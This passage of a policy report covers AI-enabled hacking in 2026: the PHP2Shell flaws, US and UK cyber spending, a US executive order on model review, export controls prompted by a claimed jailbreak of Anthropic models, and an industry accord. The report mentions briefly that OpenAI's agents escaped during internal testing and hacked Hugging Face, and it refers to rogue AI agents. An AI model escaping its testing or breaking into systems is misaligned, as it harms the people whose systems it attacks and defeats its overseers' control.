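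Some of these obstacles matter much less to attackers. A criminal can use a tool that fails nine times out of ten if the tenth attempt makes money, but a hospital can't let its security software shut down the wrong machine. One of GAO's 16 policy options is to require a person to approve AI security actions with serious consequences. This would prevent some accidents but also slow the response to a fast, automated attack.

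### The PHP flaws

Project Glasswing began with thousands of known flaws, of which maintainers had fixed fewer than 1%. The balance between attack and defence depends much more on how many repairs are installed than on how many flaws are discovered. The repair workload is also growing. Researchers were on course to discover about twice as many software vulnerabilities in 2026 as in 2025, itself a record year, according to The Straits Times' *Websites go dark worldwide as AI uncovers flaws in code* (2026).

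A fuller test came in October 2026 with two flaws in PHP, a programming language that runs about 70% of the world's websites. The flaws, together called PHP2Shell, could let an attacker take over a web server without a password. The security firm Calif found them in August with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, during an audit OpenAI paid for. Weeks later Wiz, a security company owned by Google, independently found the same flaws, also with AI. Both told PHP's developers privately, which gave defenders about two months to prepare.

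PHP's developers had known about the flaws since at least 2024. They had considered several fixes, but the work stalled because each had drawbacks and they saw no practical way for anyone to exploit the flaws. The PHP Foundation called the delay "a structural failure", according to The Korea Times' *What to know about the AI-detected security bug* (2026). A Wiz researcher told WIRED that an attacker could not have used the bug, "at least, not a human one", according to The Vanguard USA's *PHP2Shell*. Calif's researchers needed human expertise as well as AI to build their exploits, but the case suggests that AI can make old and apparently harmless flaws dangerous. Many other software projects probably have similar flaws that their developers judged too hard to exploit.

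Details leaked online on 20 October, a day before the fix was due. When the fix came out, the US National Security Agency told organisations to install it immediately or take vulnerable systems offline. Britain took 32 government services offline, mostly as a precaution, and agencies in countries including Finland and Australia shut down websites. Cloudflare, which filters traffic for many websites, had switched on protection for its customers, including those who pay nothing, about nine hours before the announcement. Its chief executive reported tens of thousands of attempted attacks in the first 45 minutes and millions by the next day.

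Few of the attempts seem to have worked. *PHP2Shell ‘more complicated than expected to exploit’, BSI says* (Constantin, 2026) reported that German, Dutch and Japanese officials had seen no successful break-ins by 22 October. Four days later the US cyber security agency, CISA, confirmed that attackers were exploiting the flaws. Entrevue's *PHP Vulnerabilities* (2026) reported that hackers linked to China had taken over 25 servers in four countries. The security company Palo Alto Networks withdrew a claim that attackers had used the flaws to break into a European government.

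Amazon recorded an attempted attack on 17 October, four days before the flaws were fixed, and could not tell how the attacker knew what to do. The attacker may have learned it from a leak, but Wiz had found the same flaws independently, so an attacker with a good AI model could have done so too. Finding the same flaws as attackers helps defenders only once those flaws are fixed.

Owners updated about 4.3 million PHP services on each of the first two days after the release, but the pace then fell sharply. Nearly a week after the release, 32.5 million services were still running vulnerable versions, and owners had fixed only about a quarter of those whose version was visible (the share in the last column of the slow-patching table), according to Cybernews' *PHP exploitation in full force* (2026). On 30 October, 29.6 million were still vulnerable.

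Old software was a large part of the problem. IT-Administrator's *PHP2Shell* reported that nearly 75% of services on the newest version, PHP 8.5, had the fix within a week, but only about half of those on versions 8.2 and 8.3. About 24 million services ran still older versions, for which PHP's developers had no ready-made update. For some of these versions, the developers published corrected source code that administrators had to build in themselves. These figures probably exaggerate the danger, because some suppliers repair the software without changing its version number. Most PHP services also hide their version, so nobody knows how many of those are safe.

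On the whole, the PHP episode favours defenders. They had a fix ready before the large wave of attacks, and the known damage by the end of October was small. But this took an audit paid for by an AI company, two months of secrecy and a worldwide emergency that closed public services. Defenders would find it hard to repeat that effort every week for thousands of flaws.

### Large clouds and small hospitals

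Over the next year or two, attackers will probably gain more from AI than the average defender does. They can use a new model as soon as they get it, while defenders have to find money, test fixes and replace old equipment. CSIS expects "severe vulnerability" until organisations have fully deployed AI defences, and notes that the best results for such defences still come from pilots and controlled settings.

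In the longer run, defenders have a good chance of doing better. A software company can search its own code before release, so attackers never see many of the flaws. If AI also makes fixes quick to write and test, system owners could install nearly all of them in time, and the scaling model would favour defence. The main doubt is whether AI will also write faulty code faster than anyone can check it.

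A large cloud company may be close to that point already. It has its own security engineers, can pay to search its software repeatedly and controls the machines it needs to update. It is also likely to be among the first to get a restricted model.

By contrast, a small hospital buys most of its software and may have no security specialist. Some of its medical equipment may run old software that is hard to update because staff cannot easily switch the equipment off. Early access to Astra would help the hospital little if it already has more known flaws than it can fix.

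Moving the hospital's records to a large cloud company would help, because the hospital would then share much of that company's protection. CSIS thinks moves like this may already be making small businesses safer. Cloud services do less to protect machines on the wards or pumps in a water plant, and the hospital's own connection to the cloud remains a weak point.

Relying on a few large suppliers also creates risk. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* (Nagaraj and Lee, 2026) models a financial system in which many firms use AI agents built on the same AI model. A flaw in that shared model can hit all the firms at once, so having more firms does not spread the risk. Attackers keep an advantage in the worst cases, because defenders have to improve their monitoring every time attackers improve. Nagaraj and Lee, who both work in the Federal Reserve System, think the lasting remedy is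 to depend less on any single model. Their paper is preliminary and its numbers are illustrative. The same reasoning applies to cloud hosting, which may make ordinary attacks rarer but a successful one much worse.

Governments have to worry about hospitals as well as cloud companies, because an enemy can choose the weaker target. Some fear is therefore reasonable for the next few years, even if AI eventually helps defenders more than attackers. That fear is still a poor reason to strike first by sabotaging a rival's AI project. Sabotage might delay one attacker, but criminals and other states would still have their own models, and hospitals would still have unpatched machines.

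## Whether the cyber alarm has raised government spending

Officials who expect AI to help attackers for the next few years have an obvious reason to spend more on defence. But governments were already increasing some AI and cyber budgets before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026, so a rise after that date may be unrelated. An increase is good evidence that the alarm raised spending if the money is new, officials cite AI hacking as the reason, and they had not planned to spend it before April. What they buy also matters, because spending on attack tools or more capable AI might frighten a rival, while spending on software repairs need not.

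By this test, Britain has modestly raised its spending because of AI risks, but only partly because of hacking. The United States proposed to cut funding for its main civilian cyber agency just before the alarm began, and a House committee approved a similar budget two months after. By November the White House was hurrying to rehire staff.

### A cut that came first

The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) helps federal departments, states and infrastructure companies defend their networks. On 3 April 2026, four days before Anthropic's announcement, President Trump published his budget request for fiscal 2027, which began in October. The request would cut CISA's budget by $707 million and raise national defence spending to a record $1.5 trillion, according to Security Management's *White House Budget Proposal Would Spike Spending for Defense*.

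The request also proposed cutting NIST, the government's standards agency, while increasing research on AI and quantum technology, according to Government Executive's *Cuts hit CISA, NIST and IRS in Trump’s FY27 budget* (2026). NIST houses CAISI, the centre that tests frontier models for the US government. A cut to NIST does not determine CAISI's funding, but it fits poorly with the fear of AI hacking that officials expressed a few days later.

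The White House budget office wanted CISA to return to its core mission and end "weaponization and waste", MeriTalk reported. The office, whose argument did not involve AI, accused the agency of caring more about censorship than about protecting critical systems, a reference to a long-running dispute over CISA's work on online misinformation.

Sources differ on the size of the cut. CyberScoop (2026) found a cut of $361 million in another budget document. According to AFCEA, a defence and electronics association, CISA requested $2.49 billion in its own budget justification, a net cut of just over $385 million after transfers and adjustments. Those two figures add up to about $2.87 billion, almost exactly CISA's fiscal 2025 funding. The net cut therefore seems to be measured against 2025, probably because Congress had not enacted the 2026 homeland security bill when officials prepared the request.

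That bill gave CISA $2.6 billion, $268 million less than in 2025, according to the House Appropriations Committee Democrats. The request is somewhat more than $100 million below that amount. The $707 million may count programme cuts before the transfers. The largest figure probably overstates the change in CISA's yearly budget, though all of the figures show a cut.

Which programmes are cut matters as much as the total. Cybersecurity Dive reported that Trump's budget request would end CISA's work on election security and on the safety of chemical plants, reduce its nationwide force of security advisers and sharply cut training for infrastructure operators. Small utilities with old equipment would probably miss this help most.

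Other civilian agencies would not make up the difference. An article reposted on longform.social, citing budget office tables, puts the government's total civilian cyber spending at $12.455 billion in 2026 and $12.228 billion in the 2027 request, a fall of $227 million. GovWin's *Civilian Agency Cybersecurity Budgets Vary Widely in the FY 2027 Budget* attributes a fall of about $222 million to the Department of Homeland Security, CISA's parent, so increases and cuts at other civilian agencies roughly cancel out.

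None of this shows how officials responded to Mythos. Anthropic had been warning some of them privately before the announcement, but agencies take most of a year to prepare a budget, so a warning in March would have come too late to change much. Officials can first take the alarm into account in the president's budget request for fiscal 2028, due in early 2027.

### What Congress did after the alarm

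Congress could have reacted sooner. On 11 June, the same day Senator Warner made his claim about Mythos and classified systems, the House Appropriations Committee approved the 2027 homeland security bill by 34 votes to 27 (*Committee Approves FY27 Homeland Security Appropriations Act*, 2026).

The House bill gave CISA $2.4 billion, slightly less than Trump had asked for. The committee also moved $100 million from earlier appropriations to the agency, which would roughly close the gap if it comes on top of the $2.4 billion. The House Appropriations Committee's *Homeland Security Appropriations Bill, 2027* sets aside $31 million of CISA's money to hire people for critical jobs, citing threats from "foreign adversaries, such as China". The committee's summary mentions artificial intelligence once, in a line about Coast Guard technology.

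Democrats on the committee called this a $250 million cut and pointed to attacks on hospitals, schools and utilities, according to CyberScoop's *Hill Dems hammer GOP for $250M CISA budget cut*. Republicans answered that they were removing duplicate contracts, positions and programmes.

In its 2026 bill, before anyone outside Anthropic had heard of Mythos, Congress gave CISA $227 million more than Trump had requested. The two years are not fully comparable, because the 2026 figure was a compromise between both chambers and the 2027 figure comes from one committee. Even so, the committee proposed less for 2027 than CISA's 2026 budget, which is hard to reconcile with the view that alarm quickly raises spending.

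Part of the explanation is that CISA is funded through the same bill as Immigration and Customs Enforcement, which has made the bill harder to pass (Starks, 2026, *What Democratic control of Congress means for cybersecurity*). A legislator who wants more cyber defence may still vote against the bill because of deportations, or the other way round.

Congress then put off the decision. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Continuing Appropriations Act, 2027*, a staff summary of the stopgap law, explains that agencies keep their 2026 funding levels until 11 December 2026 and generally cannot use the money for new programmes. An agency that became worried about AI hacking in the summer therefore could not usually start a new programme in response that autumn. One exception lets the Defense Department spend what it needs on "national security systems", the networks that carry military and intelligence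 information. The administration asked for that exception, but the summary does not give a reason for it.

Rocky Campione, a former chief information officer at the Energy Department, wants an AI innovation fund that could quickly give agencies money for small trials. AI changes every few months, so such a fund would suit it better than the annual budget does.

### Hiring back the defenders

Attitudes changed first on staffing. About 1,000 people, nearly a third of CISA's workforce, left in the early months of Trump's second term. IBTimes UK's *Trump Is Rebuilding US Cyber Defences After More Than 1,000 Staff Left* reports that in June the homeland security secretary, Markwayne Mullin, said the agency probably needed about 600 more people and might take a year to hire them. Raw Story's *Republicans scramble to rescue security agency after gutting it to appease Trump* (2026) describes a Politico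 report that by late July, Republicans in Congress who had voted for the cuts were trying to rescue the agency.

On 25 November the White House announced that CISA had added more than 200 people, expected to add more than 400 in the coming months, and had waived its usual hiring limits, according to MeriTalk's *White House Details Cyber Policy Reorganization, CISA Hiring Push*. These 600 or so recruits match Mullin's estimate but would still leave CISA smaller than it was in January 2025.

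The hiring push may not conflict with the proposed cut. The 2027 request would remove 867 positions at CISA and leave 2,865. If the 1,000 people who left were nearly a third of the staff, the agency had a little over 3,000 employees before they left and a little over 2,000 afterwards. Hiring 600 would bring it close to the requested 2,865, which suggests that many of the 867 positions were already empty. The administration may be refilling CISA to the smaller size it wanted all along. For now, the agency is paying its recruits from funding that the stopgap law holds at the 2026 level.

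At his confirmation hearing on 19 November, Michael LoSapio, Trump's nominee to lead CISA, would not promise to ask for a larger budget. Senator Elissa Slotkin asked whether he would recommend a larger or smaller one, given what AI now lets attackers do. He said he would have to study the gaps first and added, "I don't necessarily believe more money means more security," according to MeriTalk's *Trump’s CISA Nominee Faces Senate Scrutiny Over Budget Cuts, AI Threats*.

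He has a point, since better passwords would have stopped some of this year's AI-assisted attacks. But Slotkin was asking about federal threat warnings. In July CISA had found a threat to water systems and briefed the states, and the administration wanted to cut the programmes that give such warnings. States cannot buy that information elsewhere, because much of it comes from federal intelligence.

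### What the new majority wants

Democrats won the House and the Senate in November and will take control in January 2027. Experts interviewed for *What to expect from Democrats' cybersecurity agenda in Congress* (Geller, 2026) expect them to investigate CISA more closely and to revive cyber grants for struggling local utilities. Bennie Thompson, set to chair the House Homeland Security Committee, told Starks that CISA needs staff who can help others withstand "the scale and velocity of AI-enabled cyber-attacks". He also wants to extend a grant programme for state and local governments and give the water sector more help. Maggie Hassan, in line to chair the equivalent Senate committee, wants to reverse the cuts.

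These are the clearest statements by American legislators that AI hacking is a reason to spend more. They are still only plans, and AI has given the Democrats who wrote them a better argument against the cuts to CISA, which they already opposed.

Other events are pushing lawmakers too. On 2 December Moira Bergin, who directs the Democratic staff of the House cyber subcommittee, said that recent failures affecting airlines, banks and Microsoft had made new members feel they had to act, MeriTalk reported. One failure halted flights nationwide and left people sleeping in airports. The transportation secretary blamed it on a badly configured router, not a hacker. Voters affected by such failures may want safer computers whatever the cause.

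Bergin also explained why it is hard to win political support for this kind of spending. Politicians like voters to see what the money bought, but voters can't see a successful defence, and "it is hard to do a ribbon cutting next to some security licenses". Alarm can overcome this for a while, but a water plant has to pay for security every year, even when nobody is worried.

Some Republicans have also responded to Mythos. Anthropic demonstrated the model to members of the House Homeland Security Committee in May, and Republicans on the committee introduced four bills on AI and cyber threats in November. According to ExecutiveGov's *House Republicans Introduce Bills to Address AI Cyberthreats*, one would have CISA test a way of recruiting AI specialists from laboratories, universities and companies, and another would have it help agencies control the AI agents on their networks. Such bills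 can create programmes and duties, but the appropriations committees have to provide the money.

### Cyber Command and attack

In 2026 US Cyber Command, which runs military operations on computer networks, got dedicated funding for AI programmes for the first time, according to Axios' *How Cyber Command is building its AI cyber war playbook* (2026). The Pentagon and Congress had spent years preparing for this, so the funding does not appear to be a response to Mythos, despite its timing. The command is using the money to try commercial models and to build systems that let its operators switch between models, including Chinese open-weight ones.

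This is the American spending most likely to worry a rival. Brigadier General Reid Novotny, the command's chief AI officer, is responsible for bringing AI into both attack and defence. He said the military exists, to some extent, to be "less secure and a little bit more dangerous". He also ruled out releasing tools that act without human oversight. The first remark gives Beijing more reason to prepare than the second.

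When Axios spoke to Novotny, the government's AI testing centre and the National Security Agency (NSA), which spies as well as defends, had access to Mythos Preview. CISA, whose whole job is defence, did not, and it was also behind the NSA in the budget.

Congress may go further. The Senate's version of the 2027 defence authorization act would let contractors own and run offensive cyber operations. Starks quotes Nicholas Leiserson of the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, calling this permission "very broad". An authorization act sets policy and gives the Pentagon permission to act, while a separate appropriations act supplies most of the money. If both pass, companies could sell hacking operations to the government as a service, and would then have an interest in keeping attention on the threat. The Senate bill also has a defensive provision that would require anyone selling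 an AI product to the Pentagon to list its components.

### Britain's October package

In Britain the money is easier to connect to the alarm. On 22 April 2026, two weeks after Anthropic's announcement, the UK government (2026) promised a further £90 million over three years to help organisations withstand cyberattacks. The security minister used Mythos as an example in the accompanying speech (UK government, *Security Minister's speech to CYBERUK 2026*). But the £90 million went through existing schemes, and officials had already consulted more than 500 organisations on a national cyber plan due that summer. Mythos was probably more useful to the minister in presenting the money than in getting it.

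A larger package followed in the autumn Budget. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026) justifies it on the grounds that AI will only bring economic benefits if infrastructure, public services and businesses can withstand "cyber, biological and emerging AI-enabled threats". The industry association techUK, in *Budget Bytes* (2026), puts the package at more than £700 million, including more than £415 million for security.

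The largest security item, at £165 million, pays for a laboratory that will use AI to detect biological threats and for work on medical countermeasures. The two new projects aimed directly at hacking total £130 million, less than a third of the security total. One is a £70 million centre that will use AI to look for vulnerabilities across the economy. The other, the £60 million National Cyber Shield, will use AI agents to defend networks.

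The AI Security Institute gets an extra £120 million. This is a 50% increase on the £240 million it was promised in June 2025, according to Civil Service World's *Spending Review*. The institute studies many dangers besides hacking, but its tests of Mythos had made it much better known. techUK, many of whose members sell AI or security, had also asked for the increase in its pre-Budget submission.

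Britain had begun planning some of this well before October. SecurityWeek (2026) reported that on 27 May the head of GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, said her staff had developed a blueprint for AI-driven cyber defence "in the past few months", and that the National Cyber Security Centre published the plan as Cyber Shield in July. The work may have begun before or after Mythos, but it began too early for the PHP flaws to have caused it, though The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* mentions them as background and the Treasury announced the package only two days after governments had taken websites offline.

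The Budget also gave £40 million to a new National Agentic Security Unit, which will investigate and respond to incidents caused by rogue AI agents, according to Professional Security's *Budget comments* (2026). The unit addresses the kind of fear raised by the attack on Hugging Face more than fear of a foreign state. The Budget also lists £154 million for cyber defences, which probably includes some or all of the £130 million, so adding the two would count some money twice.

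The table applies the test to the main items in both countries.

| Item | New money? | Stated reason | Planned before April 2026? | Pays for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US: CISA request, net cut of $385m | No | Waste and alleged censorship | Yes | Less defence |
| US: about 600 recruits for CISA | Mostly replaces lost staff | Protecting infrastructure from hackers | Partly | Defence |
| US: Cyber Command's AI programmes | Yes | Using AI in military cyber operations | Yes | Attack and defence |
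| UK: resilience schemes, £90m | Yes | Cyberattacks, with Mythos as an example | Probably | Defence |
| UK: AI Security Institute, £120m | Yes, added to £240m | Risks of advanced AI, including hacking | Only the first £240m | Testing |
| UK: Cyber Shield, £60m | Yes | Cyberattacks in the age of AI | Possibly | Defence |
| UK: vulnerability centre, £70m | Yes | Cyber and other AI-enabled threats | Probably not | Defence |
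| UK: Agentic Security Unit, £40m | Yes | Rogue AI agents | Probably not | Investigation and response |
| UK: biosecurity, £165m | Yes | Biological threats | Unclear | Detection and medicine |
| UK: Sovereign AI Unit, £140m | Yes, added to up to £500m | Growth and less reliance on foreign technology | Only the first £500m | British AI companies |

The two items most clearly linked to the cyber alarm, the vulnerability centre and the extra money for the AI Security Institute, total £190 million. Neither gives Britain a new weapon, and finding flaws in domestic systems doesn't threaten other states unless spies keep some of those flaws for their own use. A rival could suspect that they will, because the vulnerability centre belongs to the National Cyber Security Centre, which is part of GCHQ.

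The Sovereign AI Unit is the spending item closest to a race for more capable AI. The government planned it in 2025 as an economic project, and the money will go partly to robotics and manufacturing, but ministers now also defend it on security grounds. "We cannot afford to rely entirely on technology built overseas," the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said in the HM Treasury announcement. Since the strongest foreign models are American, his concern was at least partly about dependence on an ally. The alarm has given ministers a second justification for this kind of industrial policy, although £140 million is too little to develop a frontier model.

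### Who can afford to set the pace

These government sums are small compared with what AI companies spend. CNA's *UK government sets out $800 million of AI security funding* valued the October package, then about £600 million, at $800 million, and noted that Anthropic had more than $12 billion in operating expenses the year before. The package would have covered less than a month of those expenses, and the extra £120 million (about $160 million) for the AI Security Institute would have covered about five days. CISA's entire requested budget for 2027 is about a fifth of the same expenses.

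The comparison is rough, because operating expenses include salaries, running models for customers and much else that does not make AI more capable. But correcting for this would not close the gap, because some of the British money will be spread over several years, leaving less for any one year, and Anthropic is only one company.

Companies have also begun to pay for defence. Anthropic's $100 million in credits for Project Glasswing is more than the roughly $80 million Britain is putting into Cyber Shield, though a credit costs the company less than its face value. OpenAI and Anthropic have offered up to £200 million in credits to Britain's biosecurity initiative, which is more than the £165 million the government is spending. This help costs taxpayers little, but it gives the companies some influence over a government that has to test their models and may have to regulate them.

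Governments are not currently setting the pace of frontier AI through their spending. Britain could not afford to. The United States could, since its $1.5 trillion defence request is more than a hundred times Anthropic's expenses, but it has chosen to buy models from companies rather than build competing ones. If the cyber alarm is speeding up AI development, extra public money is unlikely to be the main reason so far.

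Testing a model costs far less than building one, so a government can affect what a developer does without matching its spending. The AI Security Institute could check Anthropic's claims about Mythos on a small fraction of Anthropic's budget, but only because Anthropic gave it the model. More money would not have helped if the company had refused.

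## Whether the cyber alarm has produced rules or prevented them

A government that wants to test a frontier model needs either the developer's consent or a legal power to demand access. When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, the US government depended on consent, and at the end of 2026 it mostly still did. In between, President Trump cancelled the signing of an order on AI but later signed it, his Commerce Department forced two leading models off the market for 18 days, and six companies promised the White House to have their own controls audited.

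Officials had a reason to examine models before release because they feared hacking, but their fear of China was also a reason not to delay those releases. Both are national security arguments, so the same alarm could lead officials to adopt rules or to avoid them.

### The push for review

Trump had promised to undo the AI safety rules of his predecessor, Joe Biden. In 2023 Biden's White House had obtained voluntary commitments from leading developers to test their systems before public release (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access*). Trump's 2025 orders aimed to speed up AI adoption and cut regulation. Some testing continued, and earlier in 2026 the Commerce Department announced agreements that let CAISI, its testing centre, examine frontier models before release.

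After Mythos, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent became one of the main advocates of a government role. In April he said on television that some banks were better at cyber security than others and he wanted to bring them together to compare practices. *Trump explains why he postponed signing AI executive order* (Binkley and O'Brien, 2026) reports that the banks' worries led some of Trump's allies to propose better ways of getting powerful models to trusted security experts. A&O Shearman's *White House issues executive order on AI and cybersecurity* describes months of reported debate inside the administration.

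In May Steve Bannon, Trump's former strategist, and more than 60 other figures from the president's movement urged him to go much further and make testing of advanced models mandatory. *AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026) attributes this to a deep suspicion of Silicon Valley and of AI, so fear of hacking was not the only reason for the pressure for review.

### The cancelled signing

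On 20 May the White House invited the leaders of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and Microsoft to watch Trump sign an executive order the next afternoon. It called the event off about three hours before the ceremony, when some executives were already on their way to Washington. Trump told reporters that America was leading China and that he didn't want to "do anything that's going to get in the way of that lead".

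David Sacks, the former AI czar, had called Trump that morning, and one official said he had "derailed it". According to Frazier and Rozenshtein, Sacks reportedly relayed the industry's fear that voluntary review could become a licensing system in practice, slow American developers and give China the lead. Another source said simply that Trump "just hates regulation".

Trump's remark is the most direct evidence from 2026 that rivalry with China delayed a rule. But it is only the reason he gave in public, and rivalry is easier to defend as a reason for dropping a safety measure than a phone call from a friend of the industry. The order also required very little of companies, which could have ignored the review without penalty.

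Frazier and Rozenshtein thought the cancellation would backfire. Without a settled process, officials would still get access to new models, but through private channels and on terms that varied by case. If a serious AI attack then came, the White House would have to improvise under pressure, which they called "a recipe for overreach".

### The order of 2 June

Trump signed the order twelve days later. *White House Releases Executive Order on AI* (Pompilio, 2026) found the text "nearly identical" to a draft Politico published on 22 May. That draft already made participation voluntary, gave the NSA the lead in assessing models, put the Treasury in charge of a clearinghouse for software flaws and ruled out mandatory licensing.

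The notable change was a shorter period for early access. Frazier and Rozenshtein, writing about the draft, discussed a 90-day window before release. The signed text, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), allows up to 30 days. The cut may be smaller than it looks, because the 30 days come before a developer releases the model to other "trusted partners", and public release may come later still.

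The process in the order has four steps:

1. The director of the NSA uses classified tests of hacking ability to decide how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model".
2. A developer may ask the government whether a model it is building meets that threshold.
3. If the model does, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get it.
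4. The government and the developer choose the partners together, so that operators of critical infrastructure can strengthen their systems early.

This is much like Project Glasswing, except that officials help choose the members. A developer can decline at any step, and the order sets no conditions for public release. It also states that nothing in the section authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement".

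The shorter window makes the work more manageable but gives officials a third of the time to examine each model. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a think tank, pointed out that developers had recently released six models in three months. At that rate, officials would have about six models under review at once with a 90-day window and about two with a 30-day window.

Concern about hacking shaped the review in other ways. The tests cover "advanced cyber capabilities", so a model that could help design a biological weapon but was poor at hacking would not qualify. The order does not include NIST, CAISI's parent agency, among those the NSA director must consult about the threshold. The NSA has more expertise in hacking than any civilian agency, but it also exploits software flaws to spy. Because its tests are classified, outsiders can't check whether it treats all companies alike. Frazier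 and Rozenshtein warned that this could let officials pick winners and losers, though they thought the risk was worth taking.

Participation may also be less voluntary than the text suggests. Levi and colleagues expect that companies that stay out may find it harder to win government contracts or become trusted partners.

Most of the order's firm commands are directed at government agencies. The Treasury had 30 days to form the clearinghouse, which coordinates the search for flaws, confirms discoveries and decides which fixes are most urgent. That is sensible, since defenders have more trouble installing fixes than finding flaws. CISA, the civilian cyber agency, had to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities obtain security tools, though the administration was trying to cut the agency's budget. The order also directed officials to look for available money in existing grant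 programmes and the attorney general to prioritise prosecuting people who hack with AI.

Agencies had until 1 August to design the voluntary framework (Rubin, Gass et al., 2026). Even a well-designed framework would not have covered the July attack on Hugging Face, because OpenAI's agents escaped during internal testing. The order addresses who gets a model on release but does not cover training or internal testing.

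### The directive of 12 June

Ten days after the order, on 12 June, the government took the much more forceful step of requiring a licence before any foreign national could use two new Anthropic models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The requirement came in a letter to the company from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, and it applied to all foreign nationals, including those in the United States and Anthropic's own employees. Both products use the same underlying model. Fable 5 was open to the public and had safeguards against misuse, while Mythos 5 had some of those safeguards removed and went to a limited group.

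Commerce used an "is informed" letter, which tells one company that it now needs a licence. The requirement takes effect at once, without the public consultation that a normal regulation needs. According to Just Security, Commerce had often sent such letters to firms selling chips and chip-making equipment to China. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* calls the directive the first known use of American export controls on a particular frontier model.

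The letter cited two legal grounds, which Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) sets out:

- The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets Commerce place interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security.
- Section 744.22(b) of the export regulations lets it require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia.

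Mayer Brown, a law firm, thought the Commerce Department was stretching its legal authority. Commerce had never before treated an AI model itself, as opposed to its weights or source code, as controlled technology. It also treated using a model over the internet as an export, although its published opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014 had taken the opposite view of software in the cloud. Congress was considering a bill to let Commerce regulate remote access, which suggests that some legislators thought the department lacked that power. Commerce had also turned a regulation about the intelligence services of certain countries into a licence requirement for every foreigner.

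Lawfare was less critical of the directive, finding "at least a facially plausible legal framework" that the Pentagon's earlier attempt to label Anthropic a supply-chain risk had lacked. One of Anthropic's customers, a company with employees in Canada, sued to overturn it, arguing in part that it exceeded the government's powers.

Anthropic switched both models off for everyone, including Americans, so a licence rule for foreigners was in effect a ban on the product. To obey the letter any other way, Anthropic would have had to know the nationality of every user, including people who reach the models through another company's software, and it said it could not do this at short notice.

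The R Street Institute, which called the affair a fiasco, argued that export controls work only where there are physical chokepoints, such as chip shipments that inspectors can track. That is a good objection for open-weight models, which anyone can copy. It is much weaker for a model that runs only on computers the developer controls, which is how Anthropic was able to shut off every user by midnight.

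### The dispute over the evidence

The directive was about a "jailbreak", a way of getting a model to ignore its safeguards. Forecast International's *Echoes of Export Control Past* (2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, alerted officials after a researcher at his company told him about the jailbreak. Press reports summarised by Mayer Brown described it as a serious one that supposedly gave users the model's full hacking abilities, including finding unknown flaws and writing exploits for them.

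Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes a far less alarming method, which essentially consisted of asking Fable 5 to read a particular body of code and fix any flaws in it. In the demonstration Anthropic reviewed, the model found a few minor, already known flaws, which Anthropic said other public models could find without a jailbreak. Testers from the company, the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute and private firms had spent thousands of hours attacking the safeguards without finding a method that unlocked a wide range of hacking skills.

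On the public evidence, Anthropic has the better case. The government published neither the directive nor its reasons, and the letter to the company gave no details of the threat. The security experts who wrote to the government that month also denied that the models were uniquely good at hacking. But Anthropic was defending its own product, and it relied on what officials had told it and on a report it believed had prompted the decision, so officials may have seen evidence of a more serious threat that they didn't share.

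Anthropic also conceded that someone would probably find a broad jailbreak eventually. It expected close monitoring to catch abuse quickly, and it argued that its safeguards reduced Fable 5's risks to about the level of models already on the market. An official could object that this is a poor standard if those models are dangerous too, but that objection would equally justify restricting every leading developer, and the letter went to only one.

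Anthropic wanted officials to be able to block unsafe releases, but through a process set out in law, with clear rules and technical evidence, both of which the directive lacked.

### How Commerce lifted the controls

Commerce relaxed the restrictions in two stages. On 26 June it exempted certain trusted partners, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees from the restrictions on Mythos 5. The version with fewer safeguards was therefore restored first, to American organisations that run and defend critical infrastructure, while the public version remained unavailable. This order makes sense if the danger depends mainly on who uses the model.

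Commerce withdrew all the controls on 30 June. According to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026), Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had agreed to look for and address security risks, work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity. He added that Commerce could bring back the controls if Anthropic broke these commitments or circumstances changed. He also wrote on X that the government had been ensuring Fable's "alignment" with US interests (Fortune, 2026), though AI researchers normally use that word in a different sense.

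OpenAI had meanwhile limited its new GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request, and had told the government who the partners were. It called this a "short-term step" while it helped officials develop the framework in the June order. Sam Altman, its chief executive, said the process was not quite optimal. OpenAI may have agreed because it thought the request reasonable. Its main competitor had also just lost a product overnight, which must have made refusal look risky.

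Opponents and supporters of the June order could both cite the events of these weeks as evidence. Sacks had feared that voluntary review would turn into licensing, and within a month one developer needed a licence and another was releasing its model in stages at the government's request. Frazier and Rozenshtein had feared improvised decisions, and the directive was improvised, though the White House had already signed the order they preferred. The order's clause against licensing made no difference, because it only prevents officials from reading a licensing power into the section that contains it, and Commerce relied on a different law.

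### The White House accord

The next step was gentler and covered more kinds of risk. On 29 September Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* quotes its four layers of control:

1. Each company monitors its models' abilities and alignment during training and deployment, especially in areas such as cyber security, biological security and chemical threats. It also makes sure that its models do not break into systems "in unintended ways".
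2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator makes its own assessment.
4. An independent committee of the board receives the reports and oversees the repairs.

Unlike the June order, the accord covers training, and it addresses the danger that a model will attack someone on its own. By then OpenAI's agents had hacked Hugging Face, so the summer's accidents probably contributed at least as much to the accord as Mythos did. Amodei and Altman had also called for slower development earlier that month.

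The accord has no legal force, though Trump called it "morally binding". Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord creates no common auditor and sets no single testing method, so each company can choose its own examiner. The companies are to meet regularly and agree on standards. The accord provides for the outside testers that Amodei asked for in June, but gives nobody the power to block a model that fails.

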